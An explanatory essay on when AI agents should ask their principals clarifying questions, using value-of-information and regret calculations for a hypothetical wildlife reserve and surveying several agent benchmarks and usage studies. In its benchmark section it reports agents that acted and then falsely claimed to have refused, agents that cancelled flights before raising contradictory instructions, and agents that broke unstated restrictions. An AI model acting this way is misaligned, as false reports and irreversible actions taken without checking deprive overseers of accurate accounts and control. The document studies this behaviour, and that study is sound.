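The two scores can rank questions in opposite orders. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline can help the agent choose, but asking which airline the traveller prefers can't, even though the answer might reveal a lot about the traveller.

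The same thing can happen on the reserve. Suppose the hybrids have about 40 per cent wildcat ancestry. The AI could ask, "If ancestry is what counts, how much does a cat need?" If it thinks eight answers between 70 and 98 per cent are equally likely, the reply would give it 3 bits of information but change nothing, because the hybrids fall short of all eight thresholds. Asking whether ancestry or way of life is what counts would give it only 1 bit, but the answer would decide what happens to the hybrids.

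Information gain also does not depend on the stakes. If every payoff on the reserve were ten times as large, asking about ancestry or way of life would be worth ten times as much but would still gain 1 bit. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across this game, flight recommendation and online shopping. One of those alternatives asked questions until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which somebody had to tune for each task and each penalty for asking a question.

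Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information. The two scores are the same when an agent is rewarded only for being sure of the goal and there is no penalty for asking questions. Information gain is therefore a more sensible score for a researcher who wants to know what the trustees think than for an AI that has to decide what to do with the cats.

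### What would the trustees' answer be worth?

With equal weights on P1 and P2, the AI's best option without asking is to restore habitat, with an expected payoff of 5.5. If it asks and the trustees choose P1, it replaces the hybrids and gets 10. If they choose P2, it protects the hybrids and gets 8. Asking therefore raises the expected payoff to 9, a gain of 3.5 points. The AI should ask only if the delay and the use of the trustees' time together reduce the payoff by no more than that.

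| Weight on P1 | Best option without asking | Payoff without asking | Payoff with an answer | Value of asking | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Protect the hybrids | 7.2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | Restore habitat | 5.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | Replace the hybrids | 6.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | Replace the hybrids | 9.0 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 |

At a weight of 0.9 on P1, the AI would replace the hybrids anyway, and nine times out of ten the trustees would tell it to carry on, so their answer is worth only 0.8 points. If holding a trustees' meeting is as bad as losing 1 point, the AI should call one at equal weights but not at 0.9. The first and last rows have the same information gain but different values, because wrongly protecting the hybrids loses 10 points and wrongly replacing them loses 8.

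These figures are upper limits because they assume that the answer is final. Suppose the AI can only telephone one trustee, whose view has an 80 per cent chance of matching the whole board's decision. At equal weights, hearing "ancestry" raises the weight on P1 to 0.8, and replacing the hybrids is then worth 8. Hearing "way of life" lowers it to 0.2, and protecting them is then worth 6.4. The average is 7.2, so the call is worth 1.7. If the trustee's view had only a 55 per cent chance of matching the board's, the call would be worth nothing, because the little the AI learned would not change its decision to restore habitat.

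An answer is also useful only to an agent that acts on it. Huang and colleagues measure a question's value to the agent as it actually behaves, whereas the classical formula assumes a perfect decision maker. During training, they run a task twice from the same point, once with a particular question and once letting the agent continue as it otherwise would, and take the difference in results as the question's value. An AI that restored habitat no matter what the trustees told it would gain nothing from their answer, so by this measure it shouldn't ask them.

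### Choosing questions without weights

All these values depend on the weights, which here are the probabilities that the trustees would adopt each reading if asked. An AI without a good estimate of these probabilities might give every reading equal weight, but then splitting P1 in two, as in the previous section, would cut the value of asking from 3.5 to 2.7.

Regret-based elicitation avoids the problem by using no weights. *UCP-Networks* (2013) argues that minimizing worst-case regret is reasonable when nobody has a probability distribution over the user's utilities. The agent finds the option with the smallest worst-case regret, then looks for a question whose answer would reduce that regret. On the reserve, restoring habitat can lose at most 4 points compared with the best option. Any definite answer from the trustees reduces that possible loss to zero.

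The method can also choose between questions. Suppose the AI knows only a range for how much the trustees would value each plan, and the plans now include fencing off the whole reserve. (Doing nothing is still worth 1.)

| Plan | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the hybrids | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Protect the hybrids | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Restore habitat | 5 | 6 | 5 |
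| Fence off the reserve | −20 | 4 | 30 |

Restoring habitat is the safest choice. In its worst case, it is worth 5 and replacing the hybrids is worth 10. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) compares several ways of choosing the next question. In one, called "halve largest gap", the agent asks about the option with the widest range of possible values. Here that is the fence, but the answer wouldn't help the agent choose, because the fence at its best is worth less than restoring habitat at its worst.

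Another, called "current solution", considers only the safest option and its strongest rival, which here are restoring habitat and replacing the hybrids. The range for replacing is wider, so the AI asks whether that plan is worth at least 5. If the trustees say no, the AI stays with restoring habitat, whose strongest rival is now protecting the hybrids. If they say yes, it switches to replacing the hybrids. Either answer cuts the greatest possible loss from 5 to 3.

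Regan and Boutilier compared the two strategies on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. With "current solution", the agent needed fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average to find a policy it could prove was best. It finished with 68 per cent of its original uncertainty about the rewards, measured by the total width of the ranges. "Halve largest gap" cut the uncertainty to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards, the agent had almost no regret left after 200 questions and had asked about only 12 per cent of the rewards.

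An agent using regret can stop asking once the largest possible loss is acceptable or, as *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) adds, once further questions become too burdensome. However, this method counts a far-fetched reading as much as a likely one. If there were one chance in a thousand that the trustees meant P2, asking would have an expected value of less than 0.01 points. An AI that ignored this probability would still find a possible loss of 4 points from restoring habitat, and might call a meeting to rule it out.

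### Asking first or waiting for a correction

So far the agent has had one chance to get things right, but a principal can often look at what it has done and tell it to try again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system, REVOIR, that accounts for this possibility when deciding whether to ask.

REVOIR keeps its candidate goals as sentences in ordinary language. On the reserve, these might include "The trustees want to preserve an unmixed bloodline" and "The trustees want cats living free in the glens". A language model proposes the sentences and scores how well each fits the conversation so far, and the scores become weights. To evaluate a question, the model takes each sentence in turn and writes the answer that a user with that goal would give. REVOIR updates the weights on each imagined answer, estimates how well it could then act, and averages the results. In simplified form, it compares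 two values:

V_ask = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

V_act = expected reward of acting now − cost of the action + expected gain from a second attempt after a correction − expected cost of the correction

It asks only if V_ask is higher than V_act. If the user can't correct the action, the last two terms of V_act disappear.

Suppose each question or correction takes 1 point's worth of the trustees' time, and the weights are equal. Asking first gives 9 − 1 = 8. The AI could instead draft a plan to replace the hybrids and send it to the trustees. Half the time they accept it, scoring 10. Otherwise they correct it, and the AI protects the hybrids, scoring 8 − 1 = 7. Drafting therefore averages 8.5 and beats asking, because it takes the trustees' time only when the draft is wrong, if we ignore the time they spend reading it. But if the trustees would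 hear about the plan only after the hybrids were gone, their correction would come too late. Acting at once would then give 5.5 at best, so the AI should ask.

The first test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has had several versions. One language model played the user, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and no corrections allowed, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after 5.6 questions per conversation. A version that chose questions by information gain asked as many as nine and never scored above 0.540. The possible gains were modest, since answering without questions scored 0.495 and a model that had seen the right answer scored 0.619. A method that sampled 20 lines of reasoning and took a vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but processed more than three times as much text.

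When users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions. At one setting, it went from asking 5.2 questions per conversation to asking 2.4 and receiving 1.2 corrections. The information-gain version had a slightly higher best score, 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed a combined 6.9 questions and corrections to reach it, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did better by answering directly than with any method that asked questions. Its direct answers tended to list the actors from several versions of the film, and the grading had no penalty for length. Covering every reading is often a good way to answer an ambiguous question, but the AI on the reserve can't both replace the hybrids and protect them.

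The second test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated household. A user might ask for an omelette without mentioning a preference for non-dairy milk or for having drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of preferences for users from a group whose profiles it had as examples, and 56.0 per cent for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also outperformed a system that always asked by about 6 percentage points.

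Without the example profiles, REVOIR's results fell to 51.5 and 49.5 per cent, so knowing about other users accounts for roughly half of its lead over the fine-tuned model. REVOIR asked fewer questions partly because, unlike the competing systems, it was designed to weigh the burden of asking.

All the users in these tests were simulated. To check the film-style questions against human judgement, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgements matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. Of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected, people would have accepted ten, and six of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. People therefore missed some mistakes, which is a problem for an agent that acts first and relies on them for corrections.

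### What if the trustees have no answer yet?

Most of these methods assume that the principal's goal exists before the first question. In REVOIR's version of the assistance game, the user has a fixed, hidden intent from the start. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes, despite its title, that people compare options by consulting an existing preference model. This assumption suits cases where the AI is uncertain about a goal that already exists. But if the trustees have never thought about hybrids, the AI is predicting what they will decide rather than what they will report.

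The calculation for the reserve still works in that case, provided the trustees' decision actually settles which reading counts. But it doesn't account for the reply "We have no idea." If the trustees are as likely to say that as to choose a reading, and the AI learns nothing from it, the value of asking halves from 3.5 to 1.75. An AI could easily add this reply to its list of possible answers. In a similar test, simulated users gave evasive replies like "I don't remember exactly" to a fifth of REVOIR's questions. Where no corrections were possible, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods tested. But those users did have an intent that another question could reveal.

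Another problem is that an AI that looks only one question ahead can miss calls that are useful only in combination. A single call to the trustee whose view matches the board's 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing. But if two such trustees, judging independently, both say "ancestry", the weight on P1 rises to about 0.6, and the AI should replace the hybrids. The pair of calls is worth about 0.1 points, yet an AI that values calls one at a time will never make the first. Wang and colleagues avoid this short-sightedness by searching through possible sequences of questions. The search takes more computing, and because it aims to reduce uncertainty about preferences, it doesn't directly show which sequence would most improve a decision.

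An agent can also go wrong because people change their minds or because it has misunderstood how they think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated both problems in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They based the simulations on studies in which people read about two patients and decide who should get a kidney, and in which some people's priorities shift between sessions. Each simulated person weighted every feature of a case and preferred the case with the higher total. The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One chose pairs of cases close to the current estimate of the boundary between the person's two possible answers. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair with the highest expected information gain.

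While preferences stayed the same, both active methods predicted people's choices better than random questions did. Then the researchers changed the preferences partway through. In the most drastic version, the person switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 comparisons. With ten features, both active methods did no better than random questions after the change, and sometimes did worse. Unlike random questioning, an active learner uses old answers to choose new questions, so answers that no longer hold lead it to ask the wrong things.

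Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the learner had the wrong model of how people decide. In one case the simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50, while the learner assumed that they added up weighted features. The active methods were no better than random questions, or worse, when there were few features, though the Bayesian method was slightly better when there were many. The advantage also shrank as people considered more features that the learner couldn't see.

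The Bayesian method kept its lead over random questions even when people often answered inconsistently because they slipped on close calls. But when their weights varied from one question to the next, the lead disappeared at almost every level of variation.

Keswani and colleagues measured how well each method predicted people's choices, not how good the resulting decisions were, and their active methods didn't use value of information. An agent that does use it still relies on earlier answers and a model of the person, so it could fail in the same ways. Both failures seem likely with the trustees, who may change their minds about hybrids after the first few questions and may care about something that isn't on the AI's list, such as what the neighbouring gamekeepers will tolerate. The AI could guard against these failures by repeating an early question later and by including a few questions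 chosen without regard to earlier answers.

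## Do today's AI systems ask when they should?

An agent that never notices a difficult case won't ask anyone about it. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026), Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices or tell them from ties. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. Language models are a partial exception to Wang's argument, and several groups have measured how often these models ask.

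### Why an optimiser can't see a hard choice

Wang criticizes agents that pursue several objectives and pick whichever option comes out best. One way to build such an agent is to give each objective a weight and add up the results. Self-driving cars usually choose a path this way. The software scores each possible path on criteria such as safety, comfort and progress, combines the scores using weights that engineers set through testing, and takes the path with the best total. For any two paths, either one total is better or the totals are equal, so the output can never show that a choice is hard.

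The other way is to list every option that isn't dominated on those objectives. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States, discarded the dominated ones and left policymakers to choose among the rest. This needs no weights, but the list doesn't separate easy choices from hard ones or from ties. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since the cake does better on one objective. It could also include two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes equally, or two that the shopper can't rank. On the reserve, replacing the hybrids, protecting them and restoring habitat are all undominated, whether the trustees find the choice easy, hard or a matter of indifference.

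If a model gives two options a probability of one half each, an agent could perhaps treat the even split as a warning that the choice might be hard. Wang replies that a tie or a lack of information can produce the same split.

The argument seems right about what a total or a list can express, but it shows less about whether an agent will ask. The agent in the last section that calculated the value of information gave a weight to each reading of "wildcat". At equal weights, it would have called a trustees' meeting without classifying the choice as hard, though it might have wrongly taken the reply as a report of what the trustees already thought.

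### What Wang thinks goes wrong

Wang derives three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. In the blockage problem, an agent needs exact exchange rates between values, but most moral views don't supply them. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree about which values matter and are certain that no single set of weights is correct. They have no disagreement or uncertainty to resolve, yet an agent with one set of weights can't represent their view. The blockage problem is the most convincing of the three because it follows directly from what a single score can express. Wang accepts that the problem applies equally to older software, which people have long used without complaint, but thinks it matters more for AI systems because they often have broader tasks and less supervision.

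The untrustworthiness problem concerns how people would feel about such an agent. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student had found the choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him. Wang expects people to be similarly suspicious of an AI that never finds a choice hard. They may well be, but their suspicion isn't evidence that the AI decides badly, and a developer could reduce it by training the AI to sound hesitant.

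The unreliability problem is the most serious one for an agent that asks questions. Developers often train AI systems on records of what people chose. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked arbitrarily between cities they couldn't rank, or formed a preference by thinking it over. The record is the same in each case. If the trustees say "protect the hybrids" and the AI stores only that, it can't tell whether they would have minded the opposite. It could offer them the reply "neither is better, and they aren't equal", but Wang doubts that most people can distinguish this from indifference or from not knowing. The small-improvement test would separate hard choices from ties, but not from ignorance.

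### Human review and the ensemble proposal

According to Wang, Chang proposes that a machine stop at a hard choice and wait for a person. Wang objects that this would often defeat the purpose of delegating. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous, and similar problems arise in automated trading, healthcare and war. These are good reasons not to require human review of every hard choice, but they matter little on the reserve, where the AI has weeks to decide. Wang also recommends concentrating on agents that don't have to choose often or quickly. A more basic problem is that an agent can't hand over a hard choice it hasn't identified, so somebody would have to review every decision or find another way to select the hard ones.

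Wang proposes giving the agent an ensemble of scoring models, each with slightly different weights that represent one permissible way of trading off the objectives. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' scores conflict, the choice is hard.

Suppose the AI on the reserve has three models and treats ancestry and way of life as two objectives, with the payoffs from the first section. The table also includes a version of the replacement plan with a vet, which raises the plan's payoff by one point on each objective.

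| Weight on ancestry | Replace the hybrids | Replace, with a vet | Protect the hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 2.4 |

The models rank replacing and protecting differently, and still do after the AI adds the vet, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. But if the weights had been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, all three models would have ranked replacement higher, and the AI would not have recognised the choice as hard. Somebody therefore has to decide which weights are permissible before the AI can tell whether to ask, and that is close to the question the reserve's trustees haven't answered.

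The ensemble also doesn't show why its models disagree. The same three weights could be different guesses at a trade-off the trustees have already settled. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, in which engineers assume that a correct set of weights exists but don't know what it is. The difference is in how people interpret the weights, so the scores would look the same. An agent deciding whether to ask may not need to know why the models disagree, because a split is a reason to ask in either case. Wang proposes the ensemble without testing it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

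### Does the argument apply to language models?

Wang concedes that today's AI systems may not ask when they should. A language model can discuss the competing objectives in a choice and say that the choice is hard, but Wang thinks it is only playing a decision-maker by predicting text. When it compares Lisbon with Barcelona, it has no wish of its own for seafood or good weather to weigh. Wang says developers could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that this is practical, because few people have the concept of a hard choice and relying on the experts who do would make the training data unrepresentative.

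The trustees need an AI that notices that the word "wildcats" doesn't settle whether hybrids count, and tells them so before it traps any. The AI doesn't need wishes of its own to do this. Predicting text might be enough, and experiments can show whether it is.

### What agents do when a detail is missing

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) made data-science tasks with clear instructions ambiguous. In 51 of the tasks, the agent had to predict the values in one column of a dataset. In one task, about bicycle sharing, the agent was originally told to predict the column "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added an invented column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction to "predict value". After these changes, neither the instruction nor the data showed which column the agent was meant to predict.

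Five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first attempted these tasks without being able to ask anyone a question. They predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 per cent of runs, and at most 4 per cent of their final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that let a user overrule the choice. The researchers then let each agent ask one short question, which another model, Claude Haiku 4.6, answered truthfully. The wrong-column rate fell to between 2 and 24 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 63 to 24 per cent. Its average score had dropped from 0.61 to 0.32 when the task became ambiguous, and it recovered to 0.52 when the model could ask.

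The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often agents asked. With a conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94 per cent of the tasks with an ambiguous column and on none of the clear ones. But in a second set of 61 tasks, where the missing detail was how the researchers would score the work, GPT-5.4 with the same prompt asked on none of the ambiguous tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5 per cent. With a permissive prompt, agents asked more often on ambiguous tasks but also asked more needless questions on clear ones, many of them about style. No model struck the right balance on both sets with either prompt. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) had similar trouble with prompting alone. Their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. More reasoning may not help either, since Nguyen-Hien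 and colleagues found that models ask less as they reason more.

On the reserve, nobody knew there was anything to ask until the genetic tests came back. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with the same problem. Human annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five details in each task, so that an agent would usually discover the gaps only after starting work. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". A language model plays a colleague who supplies a missing detail if the agent asks about one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within three attempts.

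| Model | Database, all details given | Database, had to ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

These drops are partly due to strict scoring, because an agent passes only if it resolves every gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, so it often found most of what was missing and still failed. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23 per cent. When the researchers let Opus read the task but not explore the database, it asked about only 11 per cent. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

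### Asking before it is too late

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back before doing something they can't undo. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, generated by language models and set in simulated environments. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second differs by a single change, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool, which means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. If it asks, it gets no reply. The agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and holds back on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

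Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall of the 17 models, passing 59.5 per cent of pairs. It passed only 33.3 per cent of the pairs where the change was an ambiguous action, and GLM-5 did best on those pairs with 53.3 per cent. Because a refusal counts as much as a question, these scores measure restraint in general rather than asking in particular.

Models skilled enough to complete the first task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but held back less. The models were about equally cautious whether or not an action would change something. They declined to go ahead in 63 per cent of runs that involved a change and 62 per cent of runs that only called for a report.

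In 2.6 per cent of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An AI would make the same mistake if it neutered the hybrids before asking the trustees whether hybrids counted as wildcats.

The most recent of these benchmarks, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that whether an agent asks for clarification depends only partly on the model. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and use of tools). They took 48 tasks and made the goal, background information or restrictions either ambiguous or absent, and did 20,160 runs in total. How often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so testing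 a model in one harness may be a poor guide to how often it asks in another.

Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody answered. Unclear restrictions reduced completion by only 2 points but compliance with the restrictions by 73. Some of those agents broke rules that nobody had told them about, which isn't always poor judgement. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent had asked with the same system's average result on the fully specified task. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the violations, which suggests that most of the agents that broke the rules hadn't asked.

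### Training agents to ask

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite problem reports from real software projects to leave out certain kinds of detail, such as error messages. One model then asked questions, GPT-5, which had the full report, answered as the user, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the problem.

| Who asked the questions | Problems fixed (per cent) | Average number of questions |
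|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| Small model trained to ask | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6 | 0 |

The trained model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 per cent fewer questions. About 26 per cent of its questions sought error information, the kind of detail most strongly associated with success, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. Its training rewarded questions that the full report could answer. Without that part of the reward, success fell to 24.4 per cent, little better than asking no questions.

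Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The questioner earned a reward when the customer's reply raised the probability it gave to the customer's true goal, and nothing for staying silent. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger questioner without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell to 23.0 per cent.

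The gain is small, but there may have been little room for improvement. When one agent had the customer's full instructions from the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4 to 18.0 per cent. With the trained questioner instead, it reached 17.8 per cent. Most of that agent's failures therefore had a cause other than a missing detail.

### The hidden correct answer

In all of these tests, the researchers know what the task is supposed to mean. The agent lacks a fact that somebody else has, so the tests measure how agents handle uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues require each planted gap to have a "single unambiguous resolution". A real client who asks for a "quick" pit stop might never have decided how quick it should be, but the benchmark sets a threshold. Stoisser and colleagues come closest to testing indeterminacy. They treat the intended column only as a convention for scoring and say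 the agent's job is to recognise that the task doesn't settle which column to use. Even so, the model that answers the agent's question always has the right answer.

This matters more when developers use such tests for training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable only if the full report contains the answer. That sensibly discourages questions about a program's inner workings, which few users could answer. But if the trustees have never thought about hybrids, no record of their wishes contains an answer to "Do hybrids count?", and the question would get no credit for answerability. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid the questions it should ask when a goal is indeterminate. The reward that Deng and colleagues use can't be calculated in that case, because it requires a true goal.

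Researchers could test how AI agents handle indeterminacy by adapting the paired design of Liu and colleagues. In one version of the reserve, the trustees' old minutes would say that they founded it to preserve a bloodline. In the other, the minutes would not mention this. A good agent would find the answer in the first version without asking anyone. In the second, it would tell the trustees that their instruction leaves the question open, and it would not claim to have worked out what they meant.

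### What happens with real users

People who give work to an AI agent may not have settled what they want, and their tasks have no answer key. The largest study of such people is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, Claude asked in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted in 7.1 per cent.

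Anthropic takes the increase in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Another, simpler explanation is that complex tasks involve more decisions, so even an agent that chose at random when to ask would probably ask more often on them.

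Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent), ask for missing passwords or access (12 per cent), and get approval before acting (11 per cent). Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups. Only the requests for clarification are plainly questions about what the goal requires. A choice between approaches might be purely technical, or it might involve a trade-off the user had never considered, such as speed against ease of maintenance, and the study doesn't separate the two.

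Users seem to make most of the decisions about what to build. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The figures don't measure how many of those planning decisions people made before Claude raised the matter.

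Experienced users check less in advance. According to the February study, new users let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to around 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions.

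## What does asking cost?

The calculations so far deducted 1 point for each question the AI asked the trustees. That point stood for several drawbacks of asking. The trustees have to put down other work to read and answer the question, and the AI may sit idle until they reply. If the question is hard, they have to make a decision they might prefer to avoid. If the AI asks often, they may start answering without thinking. It helps to consider these drawbacks separately, because reducing one can increase another.

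### Reading, interruption and delay

Researchers who test clarifying questions mostly count how many are asked. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from 700 software problem reports, the share that an agent fixed without asking anything fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent, so asking could help a lot. But they found that extra questions often brought no improvement, or made results worse, because the agent then had to deal with irrelevant answers. Too many questions can therefore hurt the agent's results as well as burden the person.

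Deng and colleagues measured how much longer conversations became. The table shows the results for one of their agents on the shop and airline tasks, with a small model asking the questions.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks completed (per cent) | Clarifying turns per task | Total steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.4 | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained model | 14.9 | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Model trained to ask questions that a judge model rated highly | 13.2 | 2.9 | 29.6 |
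| Model trained to ask informative questions | 17.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 |

The untrained model added four turns to each task with no benefit. The model trained to ask informative questions added 1.3 turns but took 0.4 fewer steps elsewhere, which partly offset the extra turns. With only 165 tasks, small differences in the success rates mean little.

The simulated customers in these tests reply at once and have nothing else to do, but a trustee has other work. Asking a trustee ten questions in one email interrupts them once rather than the ten times that separate phone calls would, yet a count of questions treats both the same. Saving questions up also has a drawback, because agents on HiL-Bench discovered most of the gaps in their instructions only after they had started work.

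Delay is easier to quantify. Suppose the payoffs on the reserve build up evenly over ten years, the AI gives its two readings of "wildcat" equal weight, and the trustees are certain to settle the matter when they reply. Over the ten years, the AI expects 9 points with their answer and 1 point if it does nothing, so each year spent waiting loses 0.8 points. It could wait more than four years before asking became worse than restoring habitat at once, which is worth 5.5. If it restores habitat while it waits, each year loses only 0.35 points. An agent that can do something useful in the meantime has much less reason to avoid asking. The AI facing a moorland fire had no such option, because the kittens would have died by morning.

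### Hard questions and tired answers

A trustee who knows why the board founded the reserve can say so in a minute. But if nobody considered hybrids, then to answer the same question the trustees have to decide which cats to give up, perhaps argue about it, and then answer to the neighbours for the result. Clearer wording won't reduce that burden much, and the time they spend replying is only a small part of it.

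Repeated questions can also make the answers worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. Experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without checking them, though this may reflect skill rather than carelessness.

Even a small loss of care would matter on the reserve. At equal weights, the value of one trustee's answer depends on how likely it is to match what the whole board would decide after proper thought, as follows:

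| Chance that the answer matches | Value of the answer (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 3.5 |
| 90 per cent | 2.6 |
| 80 per cent | 1.7 |
| 70 per cent | 0.8 |
| 60 per cent | 0.2 |

If forty emails about fence posts reduce the reliability of a trustee's answers from 90 per cent to 60, asking about hybrids loses nearly all its value. An AI that weighs each question separately will miss this, because each email about a fence post seems to demand little of the trustee. It should also count the harm to later answers.

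### Paying for feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Usually it sees the reward after every action for nothing. In active reinforcement learning it has to pay to look. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* sets out the problem as follows. At each step t, the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to pay a query cost c. If it pays, it sees its reward r_t and keeps r_t − c. If it doesn't, it keeps r_t without learning what that was. Its total is

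Σ (r_t − c·i_t),

where i_t is 1 if it paid and 0 if it didn't. Unseen rewards still count, so an agent that never pays can do badly for years without finding out.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains that the agent should never ask if c is large compared with everything it could hope to earn, and should rely on what it already believes, while if c is tiny it should always ask. In between, the right choice depends on how many later decisions the answer will improve. Suppose calling an emergency meeting of the trustees costs 20 points. An answer about hybrids is worth 3.5 points on one reserve, so the meeting isn't worth calling. If the trustees run ten reserves with the same problem, the answer is worth 35 points, which is more than the meeting costs.

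Calculating this long-run value exactly is usually infeasible. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, report that it is intractable even for multi-armed bandits, so they use rules of thumb instead. In these problems, which are among the simplest in the field, an agent repeatedly chooses between a few options with unknown payouts.

### When a mistake can't be repaired

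Learning by trial and error assumes that the agent survives its errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption. Their agent faces T decisions in a row. Each time it can act, or ask a mentor, who tells it what the mentor would do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of getting through decision t without catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent wants to maximise

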